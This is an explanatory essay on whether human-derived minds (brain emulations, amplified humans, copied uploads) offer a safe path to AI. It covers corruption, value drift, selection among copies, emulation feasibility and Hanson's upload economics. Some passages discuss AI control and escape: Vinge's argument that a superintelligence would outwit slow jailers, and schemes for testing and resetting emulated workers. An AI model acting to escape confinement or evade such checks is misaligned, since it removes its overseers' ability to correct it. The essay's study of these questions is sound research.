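# Human-derived minds as a safe foundation for AI: emulation, recursive consultation, imitation and language models

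## The idea that minds made from humans are safe, and three objections to it

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people it serves want, or what is good for them. One family of proposals takes the judgment a person already has and makes it more powerful, instead of writing values into a machine. The result is a human-derived mind, a system that copies, simulates or predicts human judgment, or learns it from people. Examples include software copies of brains, procedures in which a person consults many copies of himself, and language models, which learn from human writing. The hope is that a mind with human origins will keep caring about what humans care about. This hope and the main doubts about it date from the early 1990s.

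### Building a mind or enlarging one

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence. He saw several ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, which was the goal of AI research, or people might do so through better tools, networks and connections to computers. Vinge called the second approach Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and thought it was already happening largely unnoticed. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

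He also thought IA was very likely the easier approach, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Someone building a machine from scratch must first work out what people are and then build something with all of those qualities.

The case that making people more intelligent is safe, as distinct from easy, rested largely on how badly Vinge expected AI to go. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also didn't think anyone could confine it. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they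 do. Given years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. A person who grows more intelligent seems not to need confining, because he was on the human side to begin with.

Vinge's later talks explained more of IA's appeal. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He suggested that IA might let researchers keep up with events as they sped up, and might bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to watch over those events. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) paraphrased another novelist, David Brin, who pictured the computer as an additional layer of cortex that provides processing power while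 the organic brain still provides desires and goals. Many later proposals also take their aims from a human source and their processing power from machines.

### The argument in four premises

Amplification, in the general sense, is any step that makes a mind or a source of judgment more capable, such as speed, copying, added time, assistants or enhancement. Vinge's IA is one form of it, built around a living person. Emulation, also called uploading, would make most of the other forms possible. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared making one to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do by understanding the program's language without understanding the program itself. By the same reasoning, someone who could model each small unit of a brain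 and record how the units connect would reproduce the whole person without a theory of how the person's mind works. This is appealing for alignment because the person's values would carry over along with their skills, and nobody would have to write those values down.

Vinge never set the case out as a formal argument. To get from "this mind began as a person" to "this mind is safe" takes four premises:

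1. Some human's judgment is good enough to start from.
2. The copy or model preserves that judgment.
3. Amplification preserves it.
4. Competition does not replace it with something else.

The argument needs all four premises, so an objector has to refute only one. The premise about copying holds trivially for a living person with a better computer interface, because nothing is copied. For an emulation, it requires a sufficiently exact model of the brain. For a system that merely predicts or imitates people, it requires some reason to think that the system has picked up their judgment as well as their habits. The objections from the 1990s mostly accept that the copy works and focus on what happens next.

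The premise about amplification is harder to meet for some kinds of amplification than for others. Vinge used the term weak superhumanity for a mind of human quality running at high speed, and strong superhumanity for something beyond that, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, and the same holds for people, then speed leaves the mind recognisably human but does not make it much wiser, and anyone who wants more wisdom has to alter the mind itself. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because humans, unlike dogs, write things down. They have built up several thousand years of mathematics, law and medicine with brains that have changed very little. A fast human, or a large number of them, might make a lot of progress without any alteration.

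### Corruption

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of his paper for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge admitted to some disappointment. He had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer, but he could not show that it was. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution, he argued, have left people inclined to regard competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can borrow the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A creature built from scratch might be far more benign than "one based on fang and talon".

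The objection from corruption targets the premise that some human's judgment is good enough to start from. Corruption happens when power, rivalry, manipulation or inputs that a person cannot handle distort that person's judgment. Someone may judge well all his life and still judge badly with a thousand times the power, because nothing in his life tested him at that level. The problem is worse if, as in Hanson's comparison with porting, an engineer copies a brain without understanding it, because the engineer then cannot pick out the parts to leave behind.

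In 2005 Vinge passed on a sharper version from his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted the argument but did not agree that Gannis should be that person.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) argued that evolution favours people who seek power while honestly believing that they seek it for others. He imagined four equally able people who all want to be chief of a tribe. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second says she wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone. The third believes, sincerely and wrongly, that he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth makes the same claim as the third but is lying. The first gives nobody a reason to support him, the second promises nothing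 better than her rivals would deliver, and the tribe is good at spotting liars, so the third does best. Over many generations, people like him become more common. This is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky gave no data to support it. But if he is right, a volunteer's sincerity is weak evidence that he is safe to amplify, and introspection will not help him find out whether he is.

Yudkowsky also thought it would be "untenable" to suppress the selfishness of an evolved mind, especially one that could modify itself. Even with a working uploading device, he wrote, people in an ideal world would prefer to send a Friendly AI first, an AI with benevolence as its top-level goal. The AI should already have proved blatantly more trustworthy than any human in tests where its makers fed it false information, planted biases in it and shut down half its mind. He allowed that in the real world, with other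 catastrophes threatening, people might have to settle for less proof.

On the other side, Yudkowsky noted in the same work that other instincts limit human selfishness, and that becoming a threat to one's own society was often a poor strategy even for early humans. A programmer who made self-interest an AI's only goal would get something selfish in the way a bacterium is. Yudkowsky doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists knew enough to reproduce the human limits in a machine, whereas a faithful copy of a brain would have them automatically. So the benign creature that Vinge imagined is an alternative only for a builder who knows how to make one, and the human route was attractive in large part because builders lacked that knowledge.

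Vinge's remedies addressed the elite more than human nature. In 2005 he proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. Yudkowsky's account gives some reason to expect this to help, because outsiders are less easily fooled by a person's rationalisations than that person is, and the members of a group have fewer selfish aims in common. In 2010 Vinge added that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that amplification could also be gradual. This would give other people time to catch up and to object, but it would require those ahead to wait for them. In 1993 Vinge had argued that the economic and military rewards of each advance were too great for anyone to hold back.

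### Drift

Vinge raised a further worry that applies even if the person is decent and stays decent under power. It arises in his most hopeful scenario, where humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. He thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living, it has to grow. When a mind that has far outgrown its beginnings remembers them, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

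If a mind is sped up, a problem that takes a few thousand years to appear can arrive much sooner in outside time. At a million to one, the rate in Vinge's story of the slow jailers, a thousand years of experience take just under nine hours of outside time, and one week is enough for about 19,000 years. Vinge guessed that such a fast mind would burn out within a few weeks. Speed gives a mind more time to change, even though it alters nothing in the mind directly and so may look like the most harmless kind of amplification.

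Drift is a gradual change in values, through growth, reflection or modification, that the starting person would not endorse. The possibility of drift is an objection to the premise that amplification preserves judgment. Endorsement matters because people's values change as they grow up, and few adults want their childhood values back. But this condition is hard to apply, because the starting person may be unable to understand what the later mind cares about, and the later mind, which understands both sets of values, will judge the change by the values that resulted from it.

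Vinge saw gain as well as loss in this growth. He thought the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, and that much of what people value, "knowledge, memory, thought", need never disappear. His list does not include goodwill, and a mind could keep every memory of having been human yet no longer care much what happens to humans. Those memories would then do little to reassure the people who had stayed as they were, and Vinge hoped only that such people would be treated benignly.

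The worry about corruption is that human motives will survive amplification, while the worry about drift is that they won't, so measures against one can conflict with measures against the other. A designer who freezes the mind to prevent drift also preserves its inherited aggression, and one who edits out the aggression makes the kind of change that can cause drift. Vinge's advice to go slowly helps with the elite, but values can still change slowly, and a slow change may be harder to notice.

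### Selection

The remaining objection is that scruples could put a human-derived mind at a competitive disadvantage, even if no mind goes bad or changes. Vinge argued something similar about AIs with built-in rules: any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than versions without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

Hanson worked the idea out for uploads. He argues that if copying is cheap, investors and the uploads themselves will keep copying capable workers until wages fall very low, and most workers will be copies of the few people most willing to live and work on those terms. Those people's values will then dominate, even if every copy is faithful to its original and the first upload had excellent judgment.

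Selection here means that copying and competition favour the variants that succeed, whatever becomes of the original values. It could therefore replace the judgment the designers started with, which the case for safety assumes competition will not do. Even careful checks of individual minds will not reveal this, because what changes is the number of each variant. By 2010 Vinge thought that the unit of natural selection in the new era might be the most important question for long-term optimism. A copy that holds back for the common good loses ground if single copies compete, but restraint among members could be an advantage if whole families or societies of copies compete. Vinge left open whether people would discover the answer or have to create it.

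His remedy for corruption has a cost here. Spreading amplification widely makes a small elite less likely, and it also multiplies the competitors.

### Answered, moved or inherited

A later design can answer, move or inherit each of these objections. It answers an objection if it removes or bounds the cause, moves it if the cause reappears in another part of the design, and inherits it if the designer simply assumes the cause is absent.

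Suppose the operators of an emulated adviser delete him every evening and start a fresh copy from the same saved state the next morning. This limits drift within each copy, because none lives long enough to change much. But if the work takes longer than a day, each copy has to leave notes for the next, and drift can build up in the notes. Each copy starts from the opinions the previous one recorded, and after a few thousand mornings the notes may recommend things that the man in the saved state would never have agreed to. If the operators chose this man because they assumed, without testing him, that power would not affect him, the design also has the problem of inherited corruption, since every copy starts as the same untested person.

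## Emulating human brains before building other AI

In the 2000s many people who worried about AI hoped that someone would emulate a human brain before anyone built a less human kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can. Anna Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

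### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for the technology with three steps: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one at a resolution fine enough to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. This destroys the brain. Software would then trace every neuron through the images, identify its type and its synapses, and estimate how each part responds to its inputs. A computer would repeatedly update the state of every part, using a rule for each kind of part, while other programs simulated a body and surroundings. An emulated person would need both, since people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. As Hanson had argued, none of this requires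 a theory of how the mind works.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be a brain's state at time t and I its input. The brain's next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its update rule is also f, apart from differences in how it labels the states.

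The stricter definition matters because a program can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and views. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

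### What the copy has to preserve

A person's stated values and her choices could differ in the same way. A model of her writing may repeat all her opinions and still act differently from her in a situation she never wrote about, and an amplified mind will face many such situations.

Sandberg and Bostrom defined levels of success for emulation. A species-generic emulation would behave and learn as human beings in general do. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other, and would keep most of that person's memories and skills. At a further level, people who knew the original could question the emulation without noticing the difference. The scale does not list values separately, but a project that has chosen a trustworthy person needs at least an individual emulation, because a species-generic one need not resemble that person. Even the test by acquaintances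 covers only the circumstances in which they knew the person. Researchers could test an animal emulation more directly by training the animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers the training. An equivalent test for honesty or restraint under great power is much harder to devise.

An emulation probably can't match the original brain exactly, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences between the two would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a looser standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done. That seems enough to preserve a person's values, since a person's character persists despite the noise in their brain.

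How much detail a brain emulation needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed "scale separation", meaning that above some level of detail the finer events no longer affect the behaviour of the whole. For example, a programmer can reproduce what a computer does from its logic operations without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, and if brains lack it too, emulation is infeasible or severely limited. Participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly guessed that the right level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell.

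An emulation may need chemical detail to reproduce a person's values. By 2008, scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modeling all their interactions was probably crucial, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. The brain's learning rules are another difficulty, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines at length. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. One reason is that the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse twice.

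Mistakes in these learning rules might be hard to notice, even for the copy's friends. Antidepressants alter emotional processing and sleep loss impairs memory, yet the people affected remain coherent and recognisable. The memo's author expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone on long-term medication, with changes in learning, emotional control and personality. This evidence suggests that the copying premise, which the early critics mostly granted, could also fail.

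### The case for going first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon started from the claim that good copies of human brains would be a relatively known quantity. They would have human values, while the values of an AI built from scratch could be almost anything. Salamon did not treat human values as a guarantee of safety, and showed a picture of marching soldiers to make the point. But people know a good deal about human psychology, so they could prepare more for emulations than for an unfamiliar AI, by choosing candidates for scanning and designing institutions for emulations before the technology existed.

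Emulation may also make it harder to cut corners. A company racing to build a new kind of AI can make it capable and postpone the work on its motives. A team copying a brain gets the abilities and the motives from the same scan, and a copy bad enough to lose the motives might not think well enough to be useful. But drugs and sleep loss change emotion and learning in people who can still hold down a job, which is a reason not to rely on this too heavily.

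The other half of the case for emulating brains first is that the emulations would design and supervise later AI systems. Software copies of good researchers could run fast and in large numbers, which would make it easier to monitor those less human systems.

Salamon illustrated the advantage with an arms race. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leader of an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and owned enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have about four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. Even at a hundred times human speed, they would have four hundred years, longer than the time since Newton's *Principia*.

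The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to thinking. An AI experiment that takes three months on an outside computer would last 250 years for these researchers, and they could run only sixteen such experiments in a row during the four-year lead. Salamon counted slow computers as an advantage because emulated researchers could do far more thinking per unit of computing. They would therefore rely on theory instead of brute force, and the AI programs they were testing would be less likely to get ahead of them. This argument is persuasive if making AI safe is mainly a theoretical problem. If researchers have to train large systems and see what they do, they would spend much of the four thousand years waiting.

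Emulation would also require a lot of hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one early emulation running at ordinary human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It estimates that the processing alone would need roughly 4,500 to 15,000 chips, so running the emulation a thousand times faster would take between 4.5 and 15 million, out of perhaps 100 million in the world at the end of 2027. The chips would also have to be close together. The fastest signals take about a millisecond to cross a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that the parts of a real-time emulation could be no more than 300 kilometres apart without adding delays, even if they communicated at the speed of light. At a thousand times the speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

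So the example works only if computing has run far ahead of neuroscience by the time the first emulation succeeds. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation could then arrive suddenly, because the hardware to run human brains would already exist when the method first worked, and society would have little time to prepare. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, since slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The same conditions that would give one project a lead of four thousand years would therefore give everyone else the least warning. Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that much depends on computer security. A rival who could steal both a copy of the emulated researchers and the computing power to run them would eliminate the lead at once.

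### Why emulation would not last

Salamon and Shulman did not claim that a world of emulations would be safe to stay in, and Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Emulations could also alter themselves, and selection among them could erode human values. An owner could restart copies whose goals had begun to shift, or a clan of copies of one person could take over, but both forms of control have their own dangers.

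Salamon described four lasting outcomes: human extinction, totalitarian rule, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself), and a controlled one. A world without emulations is also unstable and leads to the same four possible outcomes, but she thought the route through emulation probably had better odds.

Nick Bostrom was more doubtful in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that people who build emulations first must survive two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. He thought the first would probably make the second less dangerous, but that the combined risk was very unclear. In his view, the route should appeal mainly to people who are quite pessimistic about how humanity would handle AI without emulations. His point is a fair correction to Salamon's comparison, but it doesn't settle the matter, because neither of them could measure the risks.

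### Enhancement without a specification

Emulated researchers who found a problem too hard might try to make themselves smarter. But engineers who copied a brain without understanding it would have no description of the person's values to check a modified version against. Salamon compared the brain to tangled code and warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

A project could enhance an emulated brain without understanding how it works. It could make thousands of copies, introduce small random changes in each, test them on difficult problems, and use the best performers as parents for the next round. After enough rounds of this accelerated evolution, the survivors could be intelligent enough to redesign themselves, and an intelligence explosion could begin. The tests would measure only ability, but values depend on the same wiring, so any change to values that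 does not lower the score can pass into the next generation. Most random changes to a brain would also do harm, so the process would create many damaged minds, and people willing to do this to copies of themselves are unlikely to be the most cautious.

One reply is to forgo enhancement and rely on speed and copying alone. This best fits the argument from a known quantity, since an edited brain is no longer a known quantity. The emulations would be less powerful but would still have the four thousand years of thinking, along with whatever drift that brings. A less strict reply allows a few rounds of selection with long pauses between them. The improved minds would use each pause to work out how to limit further changes to their values, and would stop the selection once they were clever enough to design a safe AI by other means.

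Observers might also have a chance to intervene. Finding out whether a mind can solve a hard problem takes time, so each round would last a long while for the emulations involved, and other emulations running at the same speed could watch. But all of these replies assume that nobody else presses ahead. A single well-run project could keep to them, but a dozen competing companies probably could not. This favours a monopoly or strict regulation, though Vinge had good reason to fear an amplified elite.

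### Helping the wrong technology

Another objection is that work on emulation could also advance other kinds of AI. Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three inputs to emulation, and conceded that progress in all of them would also speed up brain-like AI. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that even partial success could help AI, for instance if researchers found that the circuits and learning rules of the cortex made a good general learning system. Engineers could then use those without copying anyone's brain, and the resulting AI would have something like a human's capacity to learn but none of any particular person's commitments. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, thought such "neuromorphic" AI especially dangerous, and worried that a push for emulation might produce it before emulation succeeded.

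Supporters can try to fund the parts of emulation research that help other AI least. Better scanning seems less useful to an AI company than better models of how neurons learn, so a cautious donor might fund microscopes first and leave the models until later. Scanning could still help AI companies, though, because recordings and maps of brains could serve as training data. And a donor can only postpone the riskier work on models, because emulation eventually needs the rules by which neurons learn.

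The objection has weakened somewhat as AI has advanced by other routes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would speed up AI progress by about one day. That number deserves little weight, since it comes from an appendix, and the author says that an AI model mostly wrote the appendices. The reasoning behind it is simpler and stronger. Neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. Much of the recent help has gone from AI to neuroscience. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI-driven tracing and faster microscopes have cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

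### A wiring map and a working emulation

News reports often confuse mapping a brain with emulating it. A connectome, or wiring map, records which neurons connect to which, but it leaves out most of how those connections work, including their strength, the chemicals that affect them and how they change with experience. Research on the fruit fly shows how far mapping a brain is from emulating it.

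In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly in September, with more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had connected it to the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber version failed on songs other than the one its creator had heavily trained it on.

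A more serious claim came in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the animated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks. The brain model came from earlier published work on feeding and grooming, which had correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and water. The connection to the body was new. Eon had not released it when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. Even if Eon's claim is accurate, the demonstration shows behaviours common to flies, so it is not evidence that the model preserves what one particular fly had learned.

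The table sets the two kinds of progress side by side, mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly maps brought up to date.

| Animal | Wiring map | Working model |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About ten complete maps | Reproduces basic movements; the leading model cannot learn |
| Fruit fly (about 166,000) | Complete for brain and nerve cord | Predicts some feeding and grooming circuits; early links to simulated bodies |
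| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged; tracing unfinished | Predicts activity in some circuits, such as those for eye movement |
| Mouse (about 70 million) | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human (about 86 billion) | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

The worm C. elegans gives reason to doubt optimistic forecasts of brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that nothing seemed to prevent an immediate attempt to emulate an invertebrate, and scientists had by then had the worm's wiring map for over twenty years. No one has yet emulated it faithfully. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints to be computing power and money for scanning, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that the models mostly lack data. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any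 animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm cover about half. Wiring maps can be scaled up because dead tissue can be preserved, whereas neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals and applying the result to large ones.

Researchers are now trying to combine the two kinds of data in fish. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article on the September fly map, describes a continuing project to map the whole brain of the young zebrafish along with its cell types and activity. For the mouse, the obstacle is still mostly making the map. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human checking of the traced neurons another $7–21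 billion. AI tracing has since greatly reduced the checking, and current projects aim to map 2 to 3 percent of the brain. Eon's stated plan to emulate a whole mouse within two years would require a complete map and a way to get from map to function, the step that has held up work on the worm.

### Whether emulation can still come first

On present trends, human brain emulation almost certainly cannot arrive before AGI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. The LessWrong memo puts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. It also notes that even the estimates for emulation assume a generic brain that cannot learn, which would be no use as a trusted adviser. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could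 bring emulation forward, but there is little sign of anyone offering that.

Salamon mentioned another order of events, in which a partly controlled AGI builds the emulations, which then help build something better. By the memo's estimate, this would take at least six months after AGI arrived, and more likely over a year, because even a superintelligent machine would have to slice tissue, stain it and test the method on mice. Trust is the larger problem, because the AI would write the software that interprets the scan, and people who could not yet specify human values would have to judge whether the emulation still had them. Anyone who could build an AI reliable enough for that job would already have solved much of the problem the emulations were meant to solve.

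A related plan is to enhance biological people first, by choosing embryos or editing genes, and leave AI safety to the smarter researchers who result. This doesn't depend on the copying premise, and the changes would be slow enough for others to notice problems. But the gains are modest. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), estimated that picking the best of ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, given good enough genetic prediction. Smarter people could also build dangerous AI faster, so the plan helps only if extra intelligence benefits safety more than AI development, which may be the case if safety is the harder problem. A child selected as an embryo today would also need about twenty-five years to become a researcher, which is longer than the memo's author expects AGI to take. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but it would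 alter minds that are already formed, which brings back the worry about drift.

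## Competition and control among copied minds

A faithful emulation of a decent person would still be software, so its owner could copy it as easily as any other program. This was one of the main attractions for people who wanted emulated researchers to work on AI safety. But easy copying would also change which minds make up the population, even if every copy were perfect.

### From one lawyer to a workforce

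Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start without her possessions, her spouse or her job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages, so the lawyer can multiply without savings as long as someone will lend the money.

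Each new copy can make the same decision for the same reasons. The copying continues until contract lawyers earn close to the least that this one woman will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their work, and her copies come to make up a large share of the profession. The same can happen in trades where no upload is trained, because investors would also lend money to train an upload and then copy it. Copies need no childhood, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers for it.

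The selection described so far changes how many people hold particular values without changing any individual's values. Hanson thinks this is too slow to matter much among biological humans. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century, but the economy usually changes faster than large families can reshape a population. Uploads could reproduce much faster, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits its parents' values.

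Few people who would make productive uploads would agree to work for bare subsistence, so if everyone's values counted equally, the upload population would stop growing early. But the few who did agree would keep multiplying after the others stopped. Hanson expected the dominant values to become those of the few early uploads "with the most extreme values", people who value life even when it is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable candidates whose values were extreme and "pliable", since these candidates would be the most likely to repay their loans.

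A safety-minded project would look for the opposite of pliability: someone whose commitments hold under pressure. But a lender does better with someone who adapts to whatever the market requires, so selection would favour the minds most prone to drift. Hanson added that somebody would probably use simulated drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, if such methods worked, and could rerun each attempt from the same starting point. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

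He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run. So would those who were shy about copying. The lineages that got the best long-term financial return on everything, including their leisure, would win. They would give up frills and have few children, because children would be a poor investment. They would also take a relaxed view of death. Suppose a new copy might earn a fortune but will more likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse the gamble, but someone who thinks losing a copy is like forgetting a party after too much to drink would accept it, and would have more descendants.

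Hanson offered all this as a forecast and favoured allowing uploads. He argued that total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. Like Eckersley and Sandberg after him, he expected delay to make the change more sudden. Computers would also be cheaper by then, which would give the first few uploads a larger advantage over everyone else.

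Hanson was also fairly unworried about a revolt by uploads. He argued that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and know that another group, such as blond people, might be next. For the same reason, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among everyone else, and thought it unwise to treat them as property. The comparison is less reassuring for a million copies of one person, who may find it much easier than short people do to agree on a plan.

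### How fast a small difference spreads

Some simple arithmetic shows how little advantage a lineage needs. Suppose that 99% of uploads belong to a lineage that grows by 10% per period, and 1% belong to another that grows by 12%, perhaps because its members take slightly less time off. After n periods, the ratio of the second lineage to the first is

(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)ⁿ

This ratio reaches 1 when n = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), which is about 255 periods. After another 255 periods the original majority has shrunk to 1%. A larger difference in growth shortens the wait:

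| Growth of the small lineage, against 10% for the majority | Periods until it is half the population |
|---|---|
| 11% | 508 |
| 12% | 255 |
| 15% | 103 |
| 20% | 53 |

The starting share matters much less. If the faster lineage begins as one upload in a million, it needs about 767 periods at 12%, only three times as long as if it began as one in a hundred. Screening out nearly all of the ruthless candidates would therefore delay the outcome without preventing it. The same replacement can happen in a population of fixed size, because only the ratio of the two growth factors matters.

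The calendar time depends on the length of a period. If each period is a human generation of 25 years, 255 periods take more than six thousand years, long enough for a civilisation to notice and respond. But Hanson later suggested, in the introduction to *The Age of Em* (2016), that an economy of emulations might double roughly every month. At 10% growth per period, the majority lineage doubles in a little over seven periods. If that doubling takes a month, the minority catches up in just under three years. If the majority stops copying while the minority doubles every month, the minority catches up in less than seven months.

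These figures assume that the advantage lasts, but it might not. A lineage that fills one trade could find fewer openings in the next, and Hanson thought that large families of copies would do worse at creative work because they all think alike. A government could also tax away the advantage. Without some such limit, the majority can become a minority even if nobody attacks it or changes anyone's mind.

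### What competition might leave out

Hanson's surviving uploads still have human lives of a sort. Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), asked whether even that would last. Many of the things people care about most, such as humour, music and love, may have spread because they helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they might not help uploads compete. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the successful minds do nothing but work. In another, uploads gradually replace parts of their minds with specialised modules bought from others, until the most efficient arrangement is a network of modules in which nobody is conscious and nobody benefits from the economy, however sophisticated it becomes.

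Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities. The scenario without consciousness depends on whether a mind can do the same useful thinking with fewer resources if it isn't conscious, and nobody knows whether it can. The scenario without fun depends only on the arithmetic above, because while one mind spends an hour on music, a rival spends that hour earning money for new copies.

This also makes the problem hard for individuals to solve, because those who keep their music are outcompeted by those who don't, no matter how much they value it. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be global coordination by a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, but it would have to be strong enough to change what competition rewards. Bostrom left open how a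 world of rivals would come to create one.

### Testing a copy and resetting it

Carl Shulman, Salamon's collaborator on the case for emulation, thought that copying minds could produce coordination as well as competition. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he described "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expected these groups to do well in an unregulated market.

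One advantage of emulations is that they would work harder. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output several times for jobs under an hour. Emulations that objected to deletion could not compete with those that accepted it.

The same method could produce workers with trustworthy motives. Testers would run many copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly as it ran. All the copies would begin with the same motives, so results from the test copies would apply to the working ones. Before a working copy had time to change, the operator would reset it by replacing it with a fresh copy of the saved state.

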